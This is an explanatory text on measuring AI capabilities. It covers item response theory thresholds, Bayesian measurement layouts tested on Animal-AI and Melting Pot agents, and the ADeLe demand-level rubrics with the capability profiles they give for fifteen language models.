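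Prompts and tools are a further problem because they may do part of the work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes what a system has stored from assistance, which is a change in the input that reduces the work needed to reach a goal or improves the result for the same work. A prompt that explains when to carry a one provides more assistance than a request to add carefully, and a prompt that includes the answer leaves the system almost nothing to do. For tools, the simplest solution is to credit the whole configuration, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro together with its program runner.

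Comparing models by giving them all the same prompt can be unfair, because the wording may happen to suit one of them. Spending the same effort on finding a good prompt for each model may come closer to measuring what each can do, though someone who types the first wording that comes to mind may get worse results. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct changes to a model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require more training. An evaluator can't tell from failed prompts alone whether a capability is latent or absent.

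In principle, researchers could look inside the model instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to define a capability. One is to specify a set of inputs on which the model reliably behaves as required. The other is to look for a computation inside the model. By this second definition, a model with a circuit for addition has that capability even if the circuit never becomes active. Finding such a circuit may reveal an ability that tests have missed, but an inactive circuit does not help a user who needs a correct sum.

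### Is 50% the right threshold?

In item response theory (IRT), a system's capability is the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success, assuming no guessing. The logistic curve is steepest there, so a modest number of items can locate the point fairly precisely. This makes it a good reference point, but most people would not call a 50% success rate competence in a task such as bookkeeping.

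The addition system has a capability of 20 digits at the 50% threshold. On the same curve, it reaches 90% only at about 9 digits and never reaches 99%, since its success rate is 97.8% even on one-digit sums. A second system with a capability of 18 digits at the 50% threshold and a steeper curve (a = 1) still succeeds more than 90% of the time at 15 digits. The first system therefore ranks higher at the 50% threshold but lower at the 90% threshold, so a ranking at one threshold can mislead someone who needs the other.

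A success rate of 50% at some difficulty can also mean that the system solves half the items every time and never solves the others, or that it solves each item on half its attempts. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two models that attempt each of ten tasks four times. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. The other solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four. Both could succeed on 24 of 40 attempts, or 60%. A user can learn which six tasks to give the first model, but has to check everything the second one produces.

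In *I.G.*, Hernández-Orallo avoids mixing the two cases by applying a threshold to each item before drawing the curve. In his example, an item counts as accomplished if the system is expected to get it right at least 70% of the time. The curve then shows the share of accomplished items at each difficulty. He does not prescribe a particular threshold, and notes that changing it effectively creates a different task.

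A much lower threshold makes sense when people can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible if the chance of success is clearly above zero, and as practically impossible if it is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest chance still plausible after 128 failures in a row. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. That could be enough for a programmer with reliable checks, or for an attacker who needs to break in only once. A doctor who gets one answer and cannot easily verify it needs a threshold far above 50%. If evaluators publish the whole curve, with repeated attempts on each item, all three can apply their own thresholds.

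## Inferring several capabilities from patterns of success and failure

An agent, here a program that acts in a simulated world, has to fetch a reward that has disappeared behind one of three walls, but it never reaches it. It may lack what psychologists call object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when they are out of sight. Or it may have forgotten which wall to look behind, or be unable to steer up a ramp and around the wall. Repeating the same task a hundred times wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

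Burden, Voudouris, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* to introduce a method for estimating several capabilities of one system at once. Factor analysis and item response theory (IRT) need results from a group of systems, but this method needs only one system's results, as long as the items vary enough and the evaluator knows what each one requires.

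Suppose the agent lacks exactly one of the three skills, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. Suppose also that it passes 10% of the tasks that need the missing skill and 90% of the others. Its failure to reach the hidden reward doesn't change the odds, because that task needs all three skills. But suppose it then reaches a visible reward at the end of a difficult course, and also passes a memory test in which nothing goes out of sight. Bayes' rule now gives an 82% chance that it lacks object permanence and a 9% chance for each of the other two skills. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation.

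Tests of language models can have the same problem. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that a test's side demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, much as they hurt younger children more than older ones. A small model may then appear to lack an ability it has, making the gap between small and large models look wider than it is.

### How a measurement layout works

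Real systems can have several weaknesses of different sizes, so the evaluator needs a more detailed model than three equally likely explanations. Burden and colleagues call theirs a measurement layout. An evaluator builds and uses one as follows:

1. Describe every item by the features that could affect success, such as the distance to the reward.
2. List the properties of the system that could matter. These are its capabilities, its biases (such as a habit of turning right) and a noise level for results that nothing else explains.
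3. Link the features to the properties with formulas, each of which gives the chance of coping with one aspect of the item.
4. Combine these chances into a probability of success on the whole item.
5. Enter the system's actual results. Software then works backwards to the capability levels that would make those results likely.

The usual formula for step 3 is the logistic curve from IRT, with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. The chance of success then depends only on the margin, which is the capability minus the demand. Here the evaluator reads the demand off the item instead of estimating it from other systems' results. The capability has the same unit as the demand. If the demand is a distance in metres, an agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres has a 50% chance of reaching a reward 20 metres away and about a 95% chance at 17 metres.

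The links form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The software starts by treating a wide range of capability levels as possible. It then uses the results to estimate a probability distribution for each capability, which is narrower when the results determine the level more precisely. The evaluator can then use the network to predict the probability of success on a new item from the estimated profile and the item's features.

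### When a strength can make up for a weakness

In step 4, the evaluator must decide how capabilities combine. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of steering to a reward and a 20% chance of seeing it. Good steering is no use to an agent that can't see where to go, so the evaluator multiplies the chances and gets 18%. Capabilities that combine like this are non-compensatory. If one could make up for a lack of the other, an average would be more suitable and would give 55%.

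Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, give everyday examples of both kinds. People who tend to forget what they meant to do can get by with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let someone drive who has never learned to work the controls. Their version of the method covers the whole range between these cases with a single formula. For an item that needs K capabilities, with margins m₁ to m_K, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−z), where

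z = α − (1/τ) log [ (e^−τm₁ + … + e^−τm_K) / K ]

The intercept α raises or lowers all the results together. When τ is close to 0, the rest of the formula averages the margins, so strengths offset weaknesses. As τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin, so the result depends increasingly on the weakest capability. For a system with margins of 3 and −1 and an intercept of 0, the chance of success is 73% if strengths fully offset weaknesses, 42% with τ = 1 and 27% if only the weakest capability counts. An evaluator who picks the wrong rule for combining the margins will therefore misjudge the capabilities behind a given set of results.

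### Animal-AI

Burden and colleagues tested measurement layouts in Animal-AI, a three-dimensional simulated arena with walls, ramps, lava and rewards. The agent sees the arena in first person and can only move around. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a set of tests in ten categories, many of which adapt experiments on animals. The first category tests basic food retrieval, because researchers can't assume that a program will seek food as an animal does. In other categories, the lights may go out or the reward may disappear from view.

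A competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, used these tests. Burden and colleagues studied 68 of its entrants, knowing nothing about how they worked, on 69 simple tasks in which the agent had to find a reward and go to it. Their layout had two capabilities, navigation and vision, along with a left-right bias and a noise level. It treated a reward directly behind the agent as one and a half times as far away as one at the same distance in front, and smaller rewards as needing better vision.

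Entrants with similar scores could have quite different profiles. For example, ocorcoll-AI passed 39% of the tasks and cocel passed 36%. On a navigation scale that runs to 5.3, ocorcoll-AI got 1.65 and cocel got 0.25. On a vision scale that runs to 1.9, they got 0.31 and 1.07. So ocorcoll-AI seems to have been better at navigation and cocel at vision. But with only 69 results per entrant, the standard deviations were large (0.90 for ocorcoll-AI's navigation and 0.51 for cocel's vision), so this difference is plausible but not certain.

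To test the forecasts, Burden and colleagues set aside a fifth of the tasks, estimated the profiles from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For entrants that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout beat always forecasting the entrant's average success rate. When an entrant nearly always passes or nearly always fails, its average already predicts most of its results.

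### Thirty artificial agents with known profiles

Nobody knows the true capabilities of the contest entrants, so the forecasts were the only check on their profiles. For a stricter test, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents by specifying how likely each was to pass each kind of task, and generated their results. Without knowing the specifications, Team B built a layout and tried to work out from the results what each agent could do.

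The 2,188 tasks came from O-PIAAGETS, an Animal-AI test of object permanence. In one type, based on a test for primates, a reward drops out of sight at one of three places, and an agent that goes up the wrong ramp can't come back. In another, the reward falls into one of up to 12 holes. In a third, based on an experiment with day-old chicks, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and when they come back on, there is only one place the reward could be. Many other tasks use the same ramps and lava but keep the reward in view, so that evaluators don't mistake an agent's falling into the lava for a lack of object permanence.

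Team B's layout had seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, moving on flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and lava. By the two teams' own comparison, its description was correct for about 75% of the agents. Four cases show where it worked and where it didn't:

| Agent | Team A's design | Team B's conclusion | Brier score, layout | Brier score, agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
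| 6 | Has object permanence but usually fails if there is lava | Has object permanence, weak with lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| 17 | Has object permanence but a poor memory | Poor memory, perhaps weak object permanence | 0.090 | 0.166 |
| 23 | Finds hidden rewards only in the three-cup tasks | Weak object permanence, trouble with platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |
| 15 | No object permanence, goes to where it last saw the reward | Has object permanence, no particular weakness | 0.026 | 0.007 |

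The layout's forecasts for new tasks were better than the agent's average for 21 of the 30 agents, equal for four and worse for five. The average is an easy baseline to beat, because it gives every task the same forecast.

Burden and colleagues also compared the estimated capability levels with the true ones, on scales from 0 to 1. The typical error for object permanence was 0.28 over all the agents, and 0.13 over the 13 agents that Team A had built only from features in Team B's layout. Guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29 if the true levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. So the estimates were good when the layout contained the right features and much less reliable otherwise, except for vision, where the error rose from 0.16 over all the agents to 0.24 over the 13.

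Real systems would probably be harder. Team A's agents followed short, explicit rules, and both teams knew the tests and the general abilities involved.

### Confident mistakes

Agent 23 had the lowest Brier score in the table, but its profile was wrong. Team B had not included the type of task as a feature. The cup tasks were the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so the layout attributed the agent's failures partly to platforms. The mistake did not affect the forecasts for this set of tasks, because "fails with platforms" and "fails without cups" predicted the same results. A cup task with a platform would distinguish the two explanations. Accurate forecasts on held-out items from the same test are therefore not enough to confirm an explanation, and evaluators also need items that combine features in unusual ways.

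The artificial agents also included two "fraudsters", agents 15 and 16, which went to where they had last seen the reward. This strategy works on every task except some of the chick tasks, and only 36 of those tested object permanence. The layout did not model this strategy, and it rated both agents near the top of the scale for object permanence, with a standard deviation of only about 3% of the scale.

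Burden and colleagues recommend revising a layout when its estimates are too uncertain, since the layout may lack an important capability or bias. The advice is sensible, but it would not have caught the fraudsters, because the estimates for them were very precise. The reported uncertainty is calculated as if the layout were right, so it does not include the chance that the layout is wrong.

Agent 17's case is milder. In the layout, object permanence depends on memory, so the agent's poor memory made its object permanence look slightly weak too. Another expert might have drawn the layout's arrows differently and inferred a different profile from the same results.

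### Later versions

Burden and colleagues think the biggest obstacle to their method is that it requires detailed knowledge of the domain and carefully built tests. In Animal-AI, at least the sizes and distances are known, because someone has to specify them to build the arena, but a contract or a medical question doesn't come with a list of measurements like these.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, saved work by using existing labels. They studied entries in the Melting Pot contest, which tests how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The organisers had labelled each of its 51 scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as following conventions or returning favours. Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of these labels, because some were duplicates and others were associated with higher scores instead of lower ones.

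The resulting profiles helped explain the contest results. Leading entries did especially well where the scenario made no demands on cooperation, while some lower-ranked ones were better at following conventions and returning favours. This is consistent with the organisers' account that the winner used a policy written by hand for particular environments. But for several entries the seven demands were poor predictors of the score, whether Tešić and colleagues used a layout or assessors, which are models trained only to predict scores. They therefore interpreted only the profiles of entries whose scores the layout predicted reasonably well. They had also chosen the demands by looking at the leading entries' scores, so a different field of contestants might have led to a different layout. The original method was meant to avoid such dependence on the systems being tested.

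Zhou and colleagues also think that relying on experts keeps the approach from scaling up, so they write general rating instructions once and have a language model apply them to any item. Prunty and colleagues combined such ratings with a measurement layout for language models, using 19,535 items and eight broad capabilities. The same few formulas apply to every item, so nobody has to draw a new network for each domain.

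They checked this version on 20 artificial agents. It estimated each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values, but the correlation for the agent's overall level was only 0.12. Raising all of an agent's capabilities by one unit and lowering the intercept α by one unit leaves every prediction the same, so both sets of values fit the results equally well. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a single intercept for all the agents together, the correlation for the overall level rose to 0.98. However, each system's estimated level then depends somewhat on which others are in the analysis.

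Prunty and colleagues generated the artificial results with the same formulas they used to analyse them. This made their check easier than Team B's, because Team B's layout lacked some of the features behind the results. Prunty and colleagues also chose τ = 1 because it gave the best compromise in these simulations. They acknowledge that whether capabilities combine in that way on real tasks still needs to be tested.

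## Demand levels: rating what a task requires

Most test items don't come with measurements of what they require, so someone has to judge it. Zhou and colleagues (preprint March 2025, *Nature* April 2026) wrote 18 rubrics, or sets of rating instructions, for making these judgements. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics to 16,108 test questions.

A demand level is how much of one capability an item requires, starting at 0 for none. An item's levels on all the scales form its demand profile, which an evaluator can compare with a system's capability profile. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four capabilities, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the item demands level 4 of the second capability and the system is only at level 2.

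### The eighteen scales

Eleven of the 18 scales cover cognitive capabilities and five cover knowledge. The other two cover extraneous demands, which make an item harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues print all 18 ratings for three questions, which are about a population, a Baron Todd and a 58-year-old man.

| Scale | What it covers | Population | Baron Todd | 58-year-old man |
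|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a body of information | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding texts and ideas | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Seeing what helps to solve the task | 2 | 2 | 2 |
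| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering one's own thinking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities | 1 | 0 | 2 |
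| Spatio-physical reasoning | Predicting how objects relate and interact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Medicine, law, business, engineering | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Customary everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
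| Atypicality | How unusual the item is | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | How long the item takes | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The question about the 58-year-old man requires expert knowledge of an applied science but little quantitative reasoning. A system that gets it wrong is therefore more likely to lack that knowledge than to be bad at arithmetic.

Some of the ratings are debatable. A question about a baron has level 0 for the social sciences and humanities, although it might seem to require history, which that scale covers. It has level 3 for everyday knowledge, which covers topics from sports players to local traditions but excludes common sense, such as knowing that soup needs a spoon and not a knife.

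Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests, so it roughly indicates the risk of contamination. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to complete the item, so each step up the scale multiplies the time by the same factor. Combining simple sums into one exercise raises its volume but not its level of quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance of getting the item wrong by guessing. Software calculates it from the number of options, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

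### From 14 abilities to 18 scales

The cognitive scales go back to *The Measure of All Minds*, in which Hernández-Orallo brought together lists of abilities from human psychology, animal research and AI. In 2019 he and Vold drew on this material to list 14 general capabilities, and his OECD chapter also discusses a list of 14 abilities. In 2021 Tolan, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote a rubric for each capability to study how AI might affect jobs. Those rubrics recorded only whether a task needed the capability at all.

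Zhou and colleagues kept the seven capabilities that suit text-only systems and dropped others, such as visual and auditory processing. They divided three of the seven into narrower capabilities, for a total of eleven. For example, they separated comprehension from expression because some tasks require the first but not the second. They also added the knowledge scales because reasoning ability alone would not explain why a system knows chemistry.

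Scales fixed in advance don't change with the sample of models, unlike the results of factor analysis. But another team could divide the same demands into different scales, so someone still has to show that these are the right ones.

### What a level means

Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, and gives three example items for each level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to stages of education.

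Zhou and colleagues also tie each level to how few people could solve the item, so that a level means the same on every scale. An item's level is the lowest number l for which at least 95% of groups of 10ˡ people would contain someone who gets it right. (The preprint has "highest", but there is no highest number, because larger groups would also meet the threshold.) If a share p of people can solve an item, a group of n people contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the last column of this table.

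| Level | Education stage, for knowledge | Group size | Smallest share of people who can solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | None | 1 | 95% |
| 1 (very low) | Elementary school | 10 | 26% |
| 2 (low) | Middle school | 100 | 3% |
| 3 (intermediate) | High school | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 (high) | Undergraduate | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 5 (very high) | Graduate | 100,000 | 0.003% |

People specialise as they continue their education, so few graduates could answer an advanced question from another field. This is why the shares look low, even though far more than 3% of adults have finished high school.

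This is a rule of thumb for writing rubrics, and Zhou and colleagues did not test groups of 100,000 people. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions unless it excludes lucky guesses. Otherwise, no question with ten options could be above level 2, because one person in ten would guess the right answer.

Some ratings look much too high. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the task may be level 4 for mind modelling. By the rating rule, fewer than three people in 1,000 could solve a level 4 item, yet most children can answer this one by about age five.

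The human raters and GPT-4o also rated a puzzle about a celebrity deciding whether to deny some gossip as level 5 for mind modelling. These levels seem to depend more on how many beliefs and intentions an item involves than on how few people can handle it. A 4 for mind modelling and a 4 for chemistry may therefore not be equally demanding.

### Is level 4 twice as demanding as level 2?

Zhou and colleagues intend their scales to be ratio scales, like length in metres. A ratio scale has a true zero, so four metres is twice as long as two. Celsius is only an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

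They interpret a doubled demand as one that halves the log odds of success, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This does not fit the logistic curves they use. On such a curve with a slope of 1, a system with a capability of 4 has log odds of 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. Under their interpretation, the log odds should be 3, 1.5 and 0.75. No other curve could satisfy the claim and still give the system a capability, because they read the capability off the curve at the 50% point, where the log odds are zero, and repeatedly halving a positive number never produces zero.

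The rule about groups of people suggests a different kind of scale, in which each step up makes success about ten times rarer. Going from level 1 to level 2 makes success about 10 times rarer, while going from level 3 to level 6 makes it about 1,000 times rarer, although both double the level. Since equal steps have a consistent meaning but equal ratios do not, this would be at best an interval scale, and only if the rule held.

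In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues mention a more general objection from research on item response theory (IRT). Stretching or squeezing a scale without changing the order of its values can produce a model that fits the data equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that the steps are equal. This matters more for claims that one model improved twice as much as another than for finding which demand exceeds a system's capability.

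The scale has no upper limit, but the rubrics currently group everything from level 5 upward into a single category, 5+. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide those items into levels from 5 to 10+ without changing the lower ratings. Their collection has very few good items at 5+, so a strong system could exhaust the hard questions before reaching the highest levels of the scale.

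### The annotated battery

The collection is called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels. Zhou and colleagues took most of its questions from benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. They looked for benchmarks where models at GPT-4's level scored below 75% and a language model could check the answers. They took up to 500 questions per task, which gave 21,996 in total.

They then removed items that GPT-4o gave the lowest mark for answer key, objectivity or clarity. A human reviewer checked 50 of the items with supposedly wrong answer keys, agreed that 32% were wrong, disagreed about 6% and could not tell for the remaining 62%. They also dropped items on which two language models disagreed about whether an answer was correct. This left 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A third of the items come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects from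 law to physics, according to the task counts on the project's website, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The filters probably make the collection tidier than the requests people send to a chatbot, many of which are vague or have no single right answer.

GPT-4o rated each item on one scale at a time. The prompt contained the rubric, the item and an instruction to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. With 18 scales, this produced 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so the same work would have taken them roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

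### How closely people and GPT-4o agree

Five of the co-authors checked a sample of 50 items for each scale, 900 ratings in all. Three of them rated each item independently. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed, and otherwise the majority decided.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected from raters who choose levels at random:

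r_WG = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random ratings)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussions. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression.

One passage of the preprint reports the figures for GPT-4o as Spearman correlations, which measure whether two raters put items in the same order. The methods section reports the same figures as r_WG values, and Zhou and colleagues also use r_WG for the 0.86 in the *Nature* supplement. The difference matters because a rater who scored everything exactly one level too high would have a perfect Spearman correlation but a lower r_WG.

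An average r_WG of 0.86 also allows for considerable disagreement. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of about 2.92. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an r_WG of 0.83, while two that are two levels apart give 0.31. GPT-4o could therefore reach 0.86 by missing the consensus by one level on about four fifths of the items, or by two levels on about one fifth. Errors of this size may largely cancel out over thousands of items, but they make a single item's profile rather uncertain.

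GPT-4o agreed with the consensus slightly more than the human raters had agreed with each other. Discussion had removed some of the individual raters' mistakes from the consensus, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a person. Zhou and colleagues attribute the raters' initial disagreements to misread terms, cultural differences, tiredness and questions beyond their expertise.

### When the annotator cannot solve the item

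Someone who doesn't understand a physics question may not be able to say how much physics it requires. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with two other language models to see how much the choice of annotator matters.

| Annotator | Average agreement with people | Formal sciences | Spatio-physical reasoning | Applied sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
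| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Llama, by far the smallest of the three, did worst on formal sciences, where a weak annotator might be expected to struggle. Yet it matched GPT-4o on applied sciences, and forecasts based on its ratings were only moderately less accurate. Ratings from a weaker annotator are therefore somewhat worse but still useful.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's ratings differed more from the human consensus on questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. They found no general pattern, with correlations that ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 across the scales and averaged −0.06. But each correlation comes from only about 50 items, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The correlation was positive for applied, natural and social sciences, as expected if missing knowledge caused bad ratings, and negative for formal sciences.

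The check has a further weakness at the top of the scale, because the human raters could not solve some of the hardest items. They and GPT-4o may agree on a rating only because both notice the technical vocabulary. For example, both gave level 5 for applied sciences to a question about which osteopathic technique suits a cancer patient with back pain, yet GPT-4o chose the right answer from ten options. Zhou and colleagues find such cases strange and suggest that both ratings may be wrong, or that the scales may have missed something. GPT-4o may also have guessed. Experts in the relevant fields would judge these items better, and could show whether the human raters and GPT-4o make the same mistakes.

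### Consistency and validity

High agreement shows that people and GPT-4o apply the rubrics in much the same way, but not that a question rated level 4 for logical reasoning tests logical reasoning, since the same features of its wording could mislead both. The human raters were also members of the team, so outsiders might interpret the rubrics differently. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there are no true levels to compare the ratings with, and look for further support by testing whether the ratings help predict success.

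Some of that support comes from items on which one demand is at least as high as all the others. Among these items, Zhou and colleagues found that higher demand levels correlated with less success on 17 of the 18 scales, and that the correlation was stronger than 0.25 on 14 of them. They attributed the exception, spatio-physical reasoning, to a shortage of suitable items.

The levels are therefore related to how hard items are for language models. But an item can be hard for a reason other than the demand being rated. A single GPT-4o rating of each question's overall difficulty also helped to predict success, though clearly less well than the full set of scales. This suggests that the profiles contain more information than a general impression of difficulty.

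A stricter test would change one demand at a time. An evaluator could reword an arithmetic problem in convoluted prose, which should raise the level for verbal comprehension without changing the level for quantitative reasoning. If the scales are valid, systems that are weak at comprehension should do worse on the new version, while the other systems' scores should barely change.

One problem with atypicality is that it can change over time. A question may be new when it is written and appear on hundreds of web pages a year later. GPT-4o also has no access to the other models' training data, so its rating is only an informed guess about what that data contains.

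### What the benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues use the demand profiles to check whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. They call a benchmark sensitive if it covers a wide range of levels on the intended capability, and specific if it demands little else.

The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning. Its 408 items in the collection also place considerable demands on nearly everything else, except spatio-physical reasoning and verbal expression. A system that fails an item may be good at logic but lack some of the required knowledge or misunderstand the text. The reasoning items in LiveBench, another benchmark, have the same problem.

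Three tests of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, cover too narrow a range of demand levels. Most systems will pass or fail nearly everything on such a test, so the result won't show how far their capability extends. MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of levels, but on many scales at once, so its average score mixes them together.

Some of these criticisms need qualifying. None of the 18 scales measures reasoning about time, so the judgement that the three tests have a narrow range is based on related demands, such as logic and arithmetic. A written test also cannot be perfectly specific, because a system has to understand a question before it can reason about it. Zhou and colleagues found very few items that make only one kind of demand. The profiles also describe only the items that passed the filters, which may not be representative for some benchmarks.

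Few items in the collection demand high levels of verbal expression, probably because the filters excluded tasks that require long answers. The near absence of mind modelling and spatio-physical reasoning is harder to explain this way, and suggests that the benchmarks of 2024 largely neglected them.

### Scales that rise and fall together

Many of the 18 scales correlate with one another, so some may be redundant. Zhou and colleagues call two scales redundant only if nobody could construct an item that is high on one and low on the other. Most correlations are low or moderate, so such items must exist for most pairs. The scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction has the only two correlations above 0.8, one with metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and one with logical reasoning.

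Two scales can be highly correlated without being redundant, because the correlation depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. For example, the benchmarks may contain few questions that require difficult logic but no new concepts. The annotator, GPT-4o, could also inflate the correlations if it tends to give high ratings to any question that looks hard. Rating each scale in a separate request should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

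Even when two demands are distinct in principle, evaluators may blame the wrong weakness if the items don't separate them, as they did with agent 23 in the Animal-AI experiment. The same can happen with abstraction and logic. Zhou and colleagues estimate each capability from the items on which no other demand is higher, so an item with level 4 on both scales counts towards both. A system that fails such items only because of weak logic will then also get a low level for abstraction. To avoid this, evaluators need more items that are high on one scale and low on the other, and Zhou and colleagues want to add such "purer" items to later versions of the collection.

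## Capability profiles of language models

Once items have demand levels, a model's capabilities can be estimated from its own results, without results from other models. Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 language models, using the 16,108 items in their collection, ADeLe. Each model's capability profile consists of 18 numbers, one per scale.

### From results to a profile

Ideally, an evaluator would measure each capability with items that require nothing else, but there are very few such items. Covering every combination of demands isn't possible either, since six levels on 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations. Zhou and colleagues settled on a compromise, which works like this for knowledge of the natural sciences:

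1. At each level, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. The question about the 58-year-old man has level 4 for natural sciences but level 5 for applied sciences, so it drops out.
2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level.
3. Fit a logistic curve to these rates. Each level counts equally, however many items it has, except that levels with fewer than 100 items count for less.
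4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's capability.

Their example is Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. Step 1 leaves 3,785 items, of which the model gets 62% right, and the curve crosses 50% at level 4.3. Now suppose someone repeats each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times. Nearly all the items would be at level 5, and the model's average score would fall below 40%. But its success rate at each level wouldn't change, so its capability would still be 4.3.

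However, copies are an easy test. The top level, 5+, has no upper limit, so new items there could be harder than the old ones, which would lower the curve.

The result also depends on the items' other demands, which step 1 allows to rise along with the level under study. Replacing the level 4 science items with others that require only recall could raise the measured capability of an unchanged model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* article that their method depends on how demands correlate in the collection.

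They also estimated the profiles from 6,179 items, after removing most of those with demands very similar to other items' demands. The profiles came out nearly the same, and testing a model this way costs about a third as much. But the smaller collection has a similar distribution of demands, so this doesn't show what would happen with a very different one. A stricter check would be to estimate each profile separately from two halves of the benchmarks and compare the results.

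### What the profiles show

Six of the 15 models are from OpenAI, five are from Meta's Llama family and four are from DeepSeek. Their average accuracy on the whole collection ranges from 10.2% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84.3% for o1. OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and the four DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which means their developers trained them to work through a problem at length before answering. The DeepSeek models are also distilled, meaning they are smaller models that learned from the outputs of a much larger one.

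A model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). The largest models have the highest levels on the knowledge scales, while small and distilled models have lower levels. Reasoning models do better on logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and mind modelling. Even the distilled model with 7 billion parameters shows these gains.

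Average accuracy can hide this difference. The largest distilled model, with 32 billion parameters, averages 74.8%, while Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion, averages 68.3%. Someone who needs a model to recall obscure facts might still be better off with Llama.

The result for mind modelling is surprising because practice in mathematics and programming would not obviously help a model work out what other people believe. Zhou and colleagues suggest that questions about beliefs require a model to separate what is true from what each person thinks is true. However, they have only about 300 items for this scale. If these were spread evenly over five levels, each success rate would come from about 60 items and have a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points.

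Zhou and colleagues also gave the reasoning models an advantage by letting them write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000. They asked the other models to reason step by step, but some of the reasoning models' gains may still come from the higher token limit. However, they ran o1 at its low setting for reasoning effort, so its profile probably understates what it can do.

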